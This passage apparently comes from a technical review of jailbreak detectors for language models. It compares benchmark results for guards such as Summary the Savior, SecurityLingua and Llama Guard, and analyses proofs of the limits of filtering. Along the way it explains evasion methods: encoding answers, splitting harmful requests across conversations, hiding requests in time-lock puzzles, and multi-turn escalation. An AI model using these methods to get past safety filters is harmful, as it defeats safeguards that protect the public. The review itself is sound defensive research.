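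Wang, Wu and colleagues ran the same two sets of SelfDefend instructions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, before training their own detectors. The table gives the share of attack prompts that each detector missed:

| Attack | GPT-3.5, quote the harmful part | GPT-4, quote the harmful part | GPT-3.5, state the intent | GPT-4, state the intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN jailbreaks | 98.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
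| DrAttack | 100% | 5% | 86% | 13% |
| Puzzler | 98% | 27% | 22% | 36% |
| Harmful requests in Bengali | 87.9% | 14.2% | 52.0% | 30.4% |

When asked to quote the harmful part of a prompt, GPT-3.5 missed nearly all of the DAN jailbreaks and GPT-4 missed almost none. Having the goal in the prompt wasn't enough for the weaker model to detect it. GPT-4 still missed more than a quarter of the Puzzler prompts with either set of instructions.

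Both models are old, but the problem remains with a newer one. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user messages from 91 conversations in which their students had successfully attacked Minerva-7B, a much weaker model. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% as jailbreak attempts, and 78.0% when the researchers added their taxonomy of attack techniques to its instructions.

The improvement came from telling the detector about attacks, so it is some evidence against attack independence. The evidence is weak because some of the students' aims, such as making the model hallucinate, aren't harmful requests in the usual sense. The test also included no harmless conversations, so the extra detections may have come with extra false positives.

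Many goals are harder to classify than a plain request for bomb-making instructions, although such easy cases make the premise about classification look the safest. A function that records keystrokes could be part of a security test or a theft, and an accurate summary of the request won't show which. Rahman and Harris's ambiguous class partly addresses this problem, but it doesn't help with mosaic prompts, where the attack can succeed even though the classifier correctly labels every part harmless.

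The remaining premise is that the prompt can't steer the reader. Wu and colleagues recognised that it might, and proposed training the detection instructions into the model to make them harder for an attacker to override. Theory gives some reason to doubt that steering can be prevented. Wolf and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied whether safety training can rule out bad behaviour. As Glukhov and colleagues summarise the result, if a model has any chance of behaving badly, some prompt can make it do so. For a reader, behaving badly would include describing a harmful request as harmless. Another team argues that models' confusion about who is giving them instructions may be impossible to fix, according to an MIT Technology Review report quoted on Slashdot in July 2026.

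Still, the attacker's task is harder than the result about single models suggests, because one prompt has to mislead the reader while leaving the goal clear enough for the target to act on. A proof that some prompt misleads the reader doesn't establish that the same prompt also works on the target. How often attackers manage both has to be measured in experiments.

### Undecidable programs and harmless parts

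Glukhov and colleagues ask whether any filter could guarantee success. They define a filter by a set P of permitted texts. The filter passes a text x if x is in P, and otherwise replaces it with a permitted text, such as a refusal. They call the filtering semantic if the decision depends on what the text means or does. Detectors that try to identify a goal are all semantic in this sense.

Their first result applies Rice's theorem (1953) to prompts and answers that contain computer programs. Rice proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. If harmfulness is such a property, no filter can label every program correctly.

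This is because a program might do something harmful only if a certain calculation finishes. To classify the program correctly, a filter would have to determine whether the calculation finishes, and no algorithm can do this for every calculation.

This rules out a filter that is right about every possible program, but a filter could still be right about nearly all the programs people actually send. It could also block every program it can't classify, which would produce more false positives.

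Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length. A later version, *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), adds that attackers may not be able to find or exploit the undecidable cases reliably. Recognizing a request for a phishing email doesn't require predicting whether a program will halt, so the theorem probably explains few of detectors' failures in practice.

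A second result does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes that the target model can apply any reversible code to its answer, and that the user can decode the result but the filter can't. For any permitted answer and any forbidden one, some code turns the forbidden answer into the permitted one. A filter that checks only the answer can't rule this out, so to be safe it would have to block every answer.

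This result applies to filters that check only the output. A filter that also checks the prompt may find the instructions for encoding the answer, and Glukhov and colleagues say that the strict impossibility doesn't carry over to such filters. The result also assumes a target model that can follow any encoding instructions without mistakes, which was unrealistic for the models of 2023.

The result about mosaic prompts covers any filter that considers one conversation at a time. Write a harmful text w as

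w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where the e's are harmless parts and S is the structure that combines them. If the user requests each part in a separate conversation, the filter never has the whole text or the structure. In the extreme case, a model that can give only two different answers could still leak a forbidden text, with one answer standing for 0 and the other for 1. At one bit per conversation and eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 conversations. This assumes that no filter blocks the prompts that set up the scheme.

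However, the attacker needs to know S, and working it out can be most of the attacker's work. For example, any text consists of letters, but getting the letters from a model is useless to someone who doesn't know how to arrange them. The danger therefore depends on how much the parts help someone who already knows how they fit together. A provider could look for related requests across conversations, but an attacker can spread the requests over several accounts or over models from different providers.

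### Filters weaker than the model they guard

The argument that a detector can interpret any prompt its target can assumes that the two are equally capable, but most detectors are smaller, to cut cost and run faster. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this gap in capability can make a detector fail.

Their main theorem starts with a program G that generates a wide variety of innocent prompts. For any such G, they show that there is a language model M′ and a second program G′ with two properties:

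- Prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful answers.
- No filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can tell these prompts from the innocent ones.

A filter that can't distinguish these attacks from innocent prompts flags both at practically the same rate. If it flags 1% of innocent prompts, it will catch about 1% of the attacks.

The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that someone can create quickly but that takes everyone else a set amount of time to solve. One version asks for

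f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two secret primes, p and q, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The only known way to solve it without the primes is to square r, then square the result, and so on t times. More computers don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. Someone who knows the primes can replace the huge exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

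A toy version has n = 3 × 11 = 33, r = 2 and t = 5. Squaring r five times, taking the remainder mod 33 each time, gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. Someone who knows the primes can reduce the exponent 2⁵ = 32 to 32 mod 20 = 12, and 2¹² mod 33 is also 4. The shortcut saves little work here, but it saves an enormous amount when t is very large.

Ball and colleagues lock a harmful request in such a puzzle, then use the locked request in place of the random choices that a language model makes when it writes a prompt. Because the locked request looks random, the resulting prompt looks like any other from G. M′ can recover the locked request from the prompt, solve the puzzle, and follow the request, but a faster filter doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle.

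The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. More importantly, M′ is a model built for the proof, and Ball and colleagues admit that its behaviour may be contrived. They reply that a filter imposed from outside should work for any model, so one counterexample rules out a general guarantee. They also cite the 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency Ethereum, in which thieves stole more than $60 million by exploiting a weakness that had once seemed purely theoretical.

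That is a fair warning about guarantees, but it doesn't show that a small detector must fail on a particular target model. Ball and colleagues' revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), adds small experiments inspired by the theorem. In most cases, requests that take extra work to recover got past two public filters more often, which suggests that the gap in capability also matters outside the proof.

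The theorem doesn't rule out a filter with as much computing time as the target. Summary the Savior runs two models based on Llama-2 7B before the target starts. The theorem therefore doesn't apply when the target is Llama-2 7B itself, because the detector has at least as much computing time, but it probably applies when the target is GPT-4.

Ball and colleagues ask who would make sure that a filter as capable as the target was itself safe. If developers could build such a filter and trust it, they might as well use it in place of the target.

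Two further theorems in the 2025 paper apply even to much more powerful filters. They assume that the model either shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key that the attacker can use to send it hidden requests. These assumptions fit a sabotaged model better than an ordinary one that someone has jailbroken.

Ball and colleagues also prove a limit for filters that check the answer as well as the prompt. They construct a case where no efficient filter can tell harmful answers from harmless ones, even if it runs for longer than the target model. But the harm in this case is very hard to compute. They have in mind something like a complex business plan whose harmful consequences nobody can easily foresee. They note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise in an answer. There is therefore still good reason to hope that output filters can catch explicit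 instructions for making a weapon, provided the answer isn't encoded.

They also consider filters that edit the prompt before passing it on. In the worst case, these filters fail if the hidden request can survive the edits, much as a robust watermark survives changes to a text. This result is relevant to systems that replace the user's prompt with a summary, though a summary in entirely new words may change the prompt too much for the result to apply.

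Ball and colleagues prove that weaker prompt filters can't offer a universal guarantee. They conclude that safety can't come from filters without access to the target's internals, but a detector can be useful without a universal guarantee. The proofs don't cover detectors such as SENTINEL, which use the target's activations, but these may still fail for other reasons.

### Detection and robust classification

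*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) offers a way to judge whether a detector's results are too good to be true. The paper is about image classifiers, where an adversarial example is an image with small changes that make the classifier give the wrong label. Many researchers thought detecting and rejecting such images would be easier than labeling them correctly.

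Tramèr proves that the two tasks are nearly equivalent. Let x be an original image and ε the largest change the attacker may make, according to some measure of distance. A robust detector labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. From any such detector, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never rejects and is robust to changes of up to ε/2:

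1. Give the altered image to the detector. If the detector returns a label, use it.
2. If the detector rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use that label.

The search always succeeds, because the original x is within ε/2 of the altered image and the detector accepts x. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector must give it the correct label.

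The search would take far too long in practice. But Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be held back by a lack of data, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did. A remarkably robust detector therefore implies a remarkably robust classifier, though a slow one.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. One had a claimed accuracy of 75% against changes of size 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that size. Tramèr's main explanation is that most developers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks.

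The theorem doesn't apply directly to jailbreaks. It requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality (a direct route is never longer than a detour) and a limit on how far the attacker can move an input. Researchers could measure distance by counting the words that differ between two prompts, but a jailbreak can add hundreds of words to a request without changing its goal, so a small limit would exclude many real attacks.

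A detector that flags unusual framings still resembles the image detectors, because it can reject a strange prompt without working out its goal. A detector that tries to identify the goal has to give the right label under any framing, which is much closer to robust classification. Detecting goals instead of framings may well produce a better detector, but it looks like the harder problem.

That problem may be solvable despite Tramèr's proof. People can usually recognise an image after small changes, so robust image classification should be achievable in principle. But the proof is a reason to be suspicious when a simple method appears to solve a problem that has resisted years of work. Rahman and Harris report attack success rates of 0% in nearly every test, and all those tests used a fixed attack set.

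## Comparisons on fixed sets of known attacks

Those zeros all come from one experiment, in which Rahman and Harris replayed the stored prompts from JailbreakBench's four attacks, 100 per attack, against Vicuna-13B, Llama-2 7B and GPT-4. With Summary the Savior in place, the attack success rate was 0% in eleven of the twelve pairings of attack and target model.

Five of the twelve pairings show almost nothing, because the attack succeeded at most 4% of the time even without a detector. The other seven are more informative:

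| Attack and target model | No detector | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Llama Guard | Summary the Savior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Vicuna | 69% | 55% | 0% | 39% | 22% |
| PAIR on GPT-4 | 34% | 19% | 1% | 13% | 0% |
| GCG on Vicuna | 80% | 4% | 17% | 13% | 0% |
| JB-Chat on Vicuna | 90% | 73% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| Random search on Vicuna | 89% | 68% | 24% | 45% | 0% |
| Random search on Llama-2 | 90% | 0% | 25% | 39% | 0% |
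| Random search on GPT-4 | 78% | 56% | 10% | 48% | 0% |

SmoothLLM makes ten copies of the prompt, randomly changes 10% of the characters in each, and follows the majority of the target model's answers. Erase-and-Check deletes parts of the prompt, runs a safety classifier on the shortened versions, and blocks the prompt if the classifier flags any of them as harmful. Llama Guard classifies the whole prompt. The only other baseline was the perplexity filter.

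The average attack success rate over these seven pairings is 76% without a detector, 29% with Llama Guard, 11% with Erase-and-Check and 3% with Summary the Savior. Summary the Savior did clearly worse than Erase-and-Check only against PAIR on Vicuna, where it labelled the successful prompts ambiguous and passed them on with a caution, while Erase-and-Check stopped every attack.

The results for JB-Chat and random search are the most reliable. Rahman and Harris report that the detector labelled all of these prompts harmful, so none reached the target model, and the attack success rates of zero don't depend on how anyone scored the answers.

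Even with zero successes in 100 attempts, the true success rate may be above zero. If 3% of such prompts succeeded, a random sample of 100 would still contain no successes about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). JB-Chat is also a single template, so the result is much weaker evidence about role-play in general than about that template.

The four attacks also favor a detector that looks for the goal, because none of them encodes the request, splits it into pieces or spreads it over a conversation.

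The experiment also contains no harmless prompts, and a detector that blocked everything would get 0% in all twelve pairings. Rahman and Harris don't report results on JailbreakBench's harmless counterparts. They measured refusals on a different set of prompts.

### Two judges in one table

Llama Guard seems to have scored only the last two columns of the table above. Rahman and Harris say the judge changed from Llama-3 70B to Llama Guard whenever a defence was in place, but their figures for SmoothLLM, Erase-and-Check and the perplexity filter are identical to those published earlier by Chao and colleagues, who used Llama-3 70B as the judge.

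The change matters because Llama-3 70B missed 5.5% of the harmful cases in the comparison with human experts, while Llama Guard missed 60.9%. If Llama Guard missed the same share of Vicuna's harmful answers to PAIR, the reported 22% would correspond to a true rate of about 56% (0.22/0.391), not far below the 69% without a detector. This calculation is rough because it ignores false alarms and the miss rate will vary with the answers, but it suggests that 22% is a low estimate. The 0% for PAIR on GPT-4 is also uncertain, because some of those prompts reached GPT-4 with a caution and Llama Guard may have missed harmful answers to them.

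Llama Guard is also one of the detectors being compared. If it misses the harm in a prompt, it may well miss the harm in the answer too, so the Llama Guard column could be too low as well.

The results for GCG on Vicuna show a small sign of this. Erase-and-Check uses Llama Guard as its classifier here, so it should catch nearly everything that Llama Guard catches alone. Yet the attack succeeds more often against Erase-and-Check (17%) than against Llama Guard (13%). A stricter judge for Erase-and-Check would explain the difference.

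Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how large such effects can get. They ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored the results in three ways:

- A keyword test counted an answer as a success if it contained no stock phrase of refusal.
- A fine-tuned classifier gave each answer a risk score.
- Qwen3-30B, a general language model, graded whether the answer refused, how specific it was and how convincing.

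Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic had a success rate of 96.0% under the keyword test, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under Qwen3. This was the highest rate of the eight attacks under the keyword test and the lowest under Qwen3. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal but give an attacker nothing useful.

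No judge was consistently the strictest. An attack based on nested fictional scenes never succeeded according to the classifier, but succeeded 37.3% of the time according to Qwen3. Without human labels for the individual answers, we cannot tell which judge was right.

Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama-2 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, Qwen3 classified none of the answers as harmful. With 100 answers per request, using ordinary random sampling, it classified at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests. The true figure may be lower, because some answers were incoherent and checking 100 answers per request gives Qwen3 more chances to mislabel a harmless one. JailbreakBench takes one answer per prompt with random sampling turned off, so the zeros for Llama-2 don't show whether a user could get a harmful answer by asking again.

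### Stored prompts and familiar goals

The experiment's main weakness is its fixed attack set, and even a perfect judge wouldn't remove it. PAIR produced these prompts when no keyword extractor was in use, so nothing steered it away from phrases that an extractor would pick out.

A replay also gives the attacker only one try against the detector, whereas PAIR could originally send up to 90 prompts per goal. If a detector and its target together stopped 99% of PAIR's prompts, a replay would show a success rate of about 1%, but the chance that at least one of 90 independent attempts succeeds would be about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues use this calculation to show why studies must report the number of attempts.

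Overlap between the test prompts and Rahman and Harris's training data, which include JailbreakBench, is a separate problem. A detector that looks for a prompt's goal benefits more from having seen that goal before than from having seen the framing. For example, a summariser that has learned to treat a particular request about a fake charity as harmful can label that request correctly even if it is poor at recognising new harmful requests.

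Leaving JailbreakBench out of the training data wouldn't have removed the overlap completely. According to Chao and colleagues, 18 of its 100 harmful requests come from AdvBench, which is also a training source. Rahman and Harris could have tested the effect of the overlap by writing new requests and putting them into the same four attacks. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the result depends on familiarity with the requests.

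### SecurityLingua on the same benchmark

Li and colleagues tested SecurityLingua, which passes the extracted intention to the target model, on the same four attacks against Llama-2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average success rate over the twelve pairings of attack and model was 35% without a defence, 1% with SecurityLingua, 4% with Erase-and-Check, 7% with SmoothLLM and 10% with Intention Analysis.

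For comparison, Li and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to detect jailbreak prompts. With this classifier, 6% of attacks still succeeded. This is the most useful comparison in the study because it shows that an ordinary trained classifier provides most of the protection without extracting any intention.

Half of the twelve pairings again had attack success rates of 4% or below without a defence, which lowers all the averages. In the other six, the average success rate falls from 69% without a defence to 2.5% with SecurityLingua, 8% with Erase-and-Check and 9% with the RoBERTa detector. Nearly all of SecurityLingua's advantage comes from random search attacks, 3% to 5% of which still succeed against it, compared with 13% to 21% against the RoBERTa detector.

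JB-Chat never succeeded on any of the three unprotected models, but it succeeded 2% to 4% of the time with the RoBERTa detector in front of them. A detector that only blocks prompts can't make an attack work better. Either the results vary by a few points between runs, or the figures for this detector count every prompt it let through, regardless of how the target model responded. The second explanation would make the comparison unfair to the detector.

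SecurityLingua's listed training sources include neither JailbreakBench nor AdvBench, so its results are cleaner in that respect than Summary the Savior's. But its training data include a large public collection of jailbreaks from the web, which Rahman and Harris also used. That collection could easily contain the popular JB-Chat template.

The cost is where SecurityLingua clearly wins. Li and colleagues measured the following on a single A100, a common data-centre chip:

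| Defence | Extra tokens per prompt | Extra time, one check after another | Extra time, checks run together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecurityLingua | 32 | 25 ms | Not reported |
| SmoothLLM | 4,260 | 2,000 ms | 500 ms |
| Erase-and-Check | About 9,000 | 4,200 ms | 880 ms |

Rahman and Harris don't report how much time or how many tokens their two generation steps take, but the overhead is unlikely to be small. If the keywords and summary came to 120 tokens and the models produced 50 tokens per second, the user would wait an extra 2.4 seconds, about as long as with SmoothLLM.

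Li and colleagues also gave GPT-4 four sets of exam and maths questions. With SecurityLingua, it refused none of them and its average score rose slightly, from 69.7 to 72.0. The RoBERTa detector rejected 2.1% of the questions and Erase-and-Check 3.8%, while the perplexity filter rejected 8.3%, including almost a fifth of the maths word problems. SmoothLLM's altered copies lowered the average score to 58.0. Exam questions seldom sound dangerous, so this is an easy test, and rejecting any of them is a poor result.

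### Filters on both the prompt and the answer

Rahman and Harris's four attacks are a small sample. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, used ten attacks, including some that encode the request, split it up or escalate over several turns. They paired each of 417 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, and tested six filters on both the prompts and the seven target models' answers.

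Their main finding is that at least one filter could detect nearly every attack. They conclude that earlier work probably overestimated how dangerous these jailbreaks are in practice, because it tested models without the filters that real services use.

Detection by "at least one filter" is a weak standard, because a filter that flags everything would meet it for any attack. PromptGuard, a small detector from Meta, flagged almost all the jailbreak prompts, but it also flagged all 417 harmless prompts.

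The results for the other filters are more informative. The table shows the share of attacks on GPT-4o that each filter missed in both the prompt and the answer, whether or not GPT-4o complied. The last row shows the false positive rate on the harmless partners.

| | OpenAI's moderation service | Llama Guard | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 50% | 48% | 4% |
| DrAttack (splits the request) | 50% | 17% | 3% |
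| CodeChameleon (encodes the request) | 41% | 13% | 2% |
| Crescendo (escalates over several turns) | 23% | 4% | 1% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 5% | 6% | 14% |

Xin and colleagues used OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model, without training it to detect jailbreaks, so its results are some of the better evidence that a detector can work across attack families if it can interpret the prompt well enough. o3 flagged 97% of CodeChameleon prompts before GPT-4o answered. Llama Guard flagged 39% and the moderation service 10%, so both relied heavily on catching the answer afterwards. This fits the argument that a detector needs roughly the target model's ability to interpret prompts.

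o3 was also slow and strict. It took about 7 seconds and cost about one cent per sample, while Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds. And it flagged one in seven of the harmless partners. The filters' mistakes included a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved, which suggests that alarming words still carry a lot of weight even with large models.

Some results should be treated with caution. For PAIR on GPT-4o, the study reports that PromptGuard flagged 99% of the prompts, so at most 1% could have got past it at both stages, yet the reported figure is 29%. The results in the table above, for four attacks and three filters, don't have this inconsistency. As in JailbreakBench, the attacks also had no filter to evade.

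### Newer guards and newer targets

Old target models are still used in this field. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), from November, reports its main result on ChatGLM3-6B, a small Chinese model from 2023. On that model, it detected 93.9% of jailbreaks from the prompt or the answer, compared with 72.0% for the best competing method.

Its false positive results are more relevant to current detectors. GuardrailAgent flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, OpenAI's moderation service 2.2%, PromptGuard 0.6% and Llama Guard 4 0.1%. In the test by Xin and colleagues, PromptGuard's rate was 100%. Different versions of the detector may explain part of the difference, and so may the harmless prompts, which Xin and colleagues deliberately matched to harmful topics. A false positive rate from one test set evidently can't be assumed to hold on another.

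*HE-Guardrail* (2026), a study of guards that work on encrypted text, shows that a target model's own refusals can make its guard look more effective than it is. Averaged over six attack families, the success rate was 11.0% with no guard and 7.1% with Llama Guard, which let 38.7% of the attacks through. Most of the protection came from the target's refusals. On ActorAttack, which runs over a whole session, all three guards in the study passed at least 98.5% of the sessions, and Llama Guard lowered the success rate only from 16.3% to 16.2%.

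*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, covering 19 attacks and 15 defences. Its results show that JailbreakBench's attacks are badly outdated. With five tries per request, the JB-Chat template succeeded on every request to Vicuna but on none to GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Without a jailbreak, 7% of requests succeeded on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4, so a detector that blocks JB-Chat on those two models is blocking prompts that no longer work.

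Newer attacks had replaced it, including SeqBreak, which disguises the request inside a structured prompt. With 36 tries per request, SeqBreak succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% of those to Claude Sonnet 4.

Luo and Han picked five effective attacks and measured how much each guard reduced the attacks' success on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Among the guards that check only the prompt, the perplexity filter reduced it by 19%, PromptGuard by 54% and WildGuard by 80%. PromptGuard and WildGuard together reduced it by 87%.

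They then tried the combinations on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with 200 harmful requests, only 13.5% of which overlapped with the earlier ones. PromptGuard and WildGuard together cut attack success by 90% on the first model and 85% on the second, and flagged 1.2% of 250 harmless prompts. A combination of six defences, covering both prompts and answers, cut attack success by 100% and 96%. This combination also rejected about 8% of the harmless prompts and, in a timing test on Llama-3 8B, added about two seconds to each answer.

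These reductions are relative, so the remaining risk depends on the starting point. An 85% reduction lowers a 98% success rate to about 15%, which is still a lot for a determined attacker. The test is better than replaying old prompts, because most of the requests were new and the attacks kept their full number of tries with the guards in place. But it didn't test attackers who adapt to a guard. Luo and Han chose the attacks by their success on unprotected models, and acknowledge that this may have excluded attacks that work well against particular defences.

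The main comparison left out the strongest commercial models, partly because attacks on them hardly ever succeeded in trial runs, even without an added guard. Some recent models are still vulnerable to some attacks, however. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 for their resistance to jailbreaks. Gemini 3 scored 95 against a set of direct jailbreaks but only 20 against PAIR. On the same two tests, GPT-5 scored 99 and 75, and Claude 4.5 scored 100 and 96. PAIR dates from 2023, but when run afresh and able to adapt to its target, it remained effective against some models that resisted nearly all the direct jailbreaks.

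## Tests of what the summary and the keywords contribute

Benchmark scores describe a whole detector, so they don't show which of its parts matter. For Summary the Savior, the best evidence on that comes from a comparison that Rahman and Harris ran on their 24,000 held-out examples. They used eleven kinds of classifier to sort the raw prompts into harmful, harmless and ambiguous, then used the same eleven kinds to sort the security-aware summaries. Five of the results were:

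| Classifier | Accuracy on raw prompts | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (best on prompts) | 81% | 95% |
| Logistic regression | 80% | 95% |
| Support vector machine (used in the detector) | 78% | 95% |
| LSTM, a recurrent neural network | 73% | 94% |
| Decision tree (worst on prompts) | 66% | 94% |

The other six also improved to 94% or 95%. The support vector machine's error rate fell from 22% to 5%, or from about 5,300 mistakes to 1,200. Rahman and Harris also plotted the word counts in two dimensions. The three classes of prompt overlapped, while the three classes of summary formed clearly separate groups.

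### A verdict inside the summary

The summaries are clearly easier to classify, but this may be because each one already states a verdict that imitates those of Llama-3.1 70B, which also labelled the test data.

The scores fit that explanation. The best and worst classifiers differ by 15 points on raw prompts but by only one point on summaries. Methods as different as a decision tree and a recurrent network would score about the same if they only had to find the word "harmful", "harmless" or "ambiguous". The remaining errors, about 5%, would then be cases where the summariser disagreed with Llama-3.1 70B, which no classifier could correct.

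This is an inference, and the summaries may instead describe the prompts so clearly that any classifier does well. Rahman and Harris could have tested this by deleting the verdicts from the summaries and retraining the classifiers, but they don't report doing so. If accuracy stayed near 95%, the descriptions alone would be enough, whereas a drop to around 80% would mean that the classifiers had mostly been copying the verdicts.

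The summariser's similarity scores don't show what the summary contributes either. Its summaries score 70% for single-word overlap with the reference summaries, far above the 33% to 45% that Rahman and Harris list for earlier summarisation systems. But a standard sentence giving the verdict would by itself raise the overlap, and the earlier systems did different summarisation tasks.

A detector that relies on a verdict in the summary can still be good. The fair comparison would then be with a model that gives the verdict directly, such as the same Llama-2 7B fine-tuned on the same labels to output one word. Llama Guard, a baseline in the benchmark test, is close to this because it's also a version of Llama-2 7B. But it was trained on different examples, so Summary the Savior's advantage over it may come from the training data rather than the summary.

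### Why a summary can't add information

Information theory puts a limit on what any summary can do. Let Y be the true label of a prompt, X the prompt and S its summary. The mutual information I(Y;X) measures how much knowing the prompt reduces uncertainty about the label, in bits. Since the summary depends only on the prompt,

I(Y;S) ≤ I(Y;X).

This is the data processing inequality. Once the prompt is known, the summary adds no information about the label, so I(Y;X,S) = I(Y;X). The prompt and summary together are at least as informative about the label as the summary alone, so I(Y;X,S) ≥ I(Y;S). Therefore, I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;S).

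For example, suppose half of all prompts are harmful and a careful reader can always tell which ones. The prompt then provides 1 bit of information about the label. If the summary is only a verdict that is right 95% of the time for both classes, it provides about 0.71 bits. The summary is less informative than the prompt, even though a simple classifier can use it far more easily.

That convenience explains how accuracy can rise even though information is lost. The inequality limits the best possible classifier, and a word counter falls far short of that. It can't distinguish "the dealer hid the drugs from the police" from "the police hid the drugs from the dealer", because both contain the same words. The summariser can state the difference in words that a simple classifier can use.

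The summary and the keywords are both produced from the prompt, so neither adds information that isn't already in it. Any gain from using them must come from what the summariser learned in training about language and harm. The keywords may still help by directing the summariser's attention.

Llama-3.1 70B produced the labels in this test from the raw prompts, so it classifies them almost perfectly by that standard. The 66% to 81% on raw prompts therefore reflects the limits of the eleven classifiers, and is little evidence of how hard the prompts are for a capable language model.

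Smaller models can also recognize harmful requests without keywords or a summary. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, asked three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters whether requests were safe. Without special training, the models correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful requests and at least 99.8% of the ordinary ones. The requests had no jailbreak framing, so the task was easier than Rahman and Harris's.

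### Word counts on raw prompts

Word counts can also do much better on raw prompts than they did for Rahman and Harris. In *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*, Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a support vector machine on more than 28,000 prompts. They removed punctuation and common words, reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms, and gave rarer words more weight. The classifier was 93.4% accurate on over 2,000 held-out prompts, almost the same as the score on security-aware summaries.

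The two figures aren't directly comparable. Rao and colleagues' classifier only decided whether to block a prompt, while Rahman and Harris's task is harder because it includes an ambiguous class. Rao and colleagues' attacks also included many machine-generated prompts with optimised suffixes. No prompt appeared in both the training and test data, but close variants of the same attack may have appeared in both.

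The classifier let through only 3.5% of attacks, but it also blocked 13% of harmless prompts, a rate of false alarms that few services could accept. The accuracy figure doesn't show this weakness. The study treats harmless prompts as the "positive" class, so its reported sensitivity of 87.0% is the share of harmless prompts that the classifier allowed.

Even so, the result shows that the advantage of summaries depends heavily on the test data. Wang, Wei and colleagues found the same dependence with naive Bayes, an even simpler word-count method. It scored 84% to 100% on raw prompts when the training and test prompts came from the same collections.

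They also showed that a classifier can score well without recognising harm. They trained classifiers on language models' internal activations, then replaced the harmful words in the test prompts with innocent ones, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The classifiers had been at least 98.6% accurate on the original prompts but wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. Accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100% when GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions, so the classifiers had evidently learned the style of the collections of harmful prompts.

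The same kind of test would work for a summariser. If it labelled a question about bread harmful because the sentence resembled its harmful training examples, the label would have little to do with the question's goal.

### What the keyword score measures

Rahman and Harris evaluated the keyword extractor by comparing its lists with GPT-4's. The extractor scored 39% on ROUGE-1, which measures overlap in single words, 24% on the equivalent measure for pairs of words, and 60% on BERTScore, which compares meanings using a language model's internal representations. They consider these scores good for a small model imitating a much larger one.

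ROUGE-1 counts the words that two texts share, so the score can be low even when the texts mean nearly the same thing. If GPT-4 lists "drug dealing" and "escape police", and the extractor lists "drug trafficking" and "avoid arrest", only "drug" matches, which is one word in four, or 25%. A score of 39% therefore doesn't show that the extractor misses most of the harm.

A high score wouldn't show that the extractor finds harmful words, either. If GPT-4 lists "story", "kitchen", "chemistry" and "bomb", and the extractor finds only the first three, then all of its words are correct and it has found three-quarters of GPT-4's. That gives an F1 score of 86%, even though the extractor missed the only harmful word.

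BERTScore handles synonyms better, but it also measures agreement with GPT-4. Neither score shows whether the keywords improve the summary. The summariser also gets the whole prompt and fixed words such as "illegal", so it might do just as well without the extractor.

Testing whether the extracted keywords help would require training a second summariser without them and comparing the two summarisers. If both performed equally well, developers could drop the extractor and save a generation step. Rahman and Harris report no such comparison, so their results don't show that the keywords contribute anything.

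### A plain summary

Another missing test is to replace the security-aware summary with an ordinary one. Rahman and Harris give a single example in which an ordinary summary lost the harmful request. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* gives an example in which the summary kept it. Vicuna summarised a PAIR prompt that placed a request for mail-fraud instructions inside a story, and the summary kept the fraud, the request for steps, the story, and the demand that the answer begin with "Sure".

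One example each way isn't enough to tell how often plain summaries lose the goal. The same study provides some indirect evidence, because it compared the results of giving the target model different rewrites of a prompt. All three attacks succeeded against an unprotected Vicuna on every one of the study's 50 harmful requests. AutoDAN, the third attack, automatically evolves hand-written jailbreaks.

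| Rewrite | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN success | Ordinary instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% |
| Paraphrase | 12% | 40% | 52% | 40.7% |
| Plain summary | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1% |

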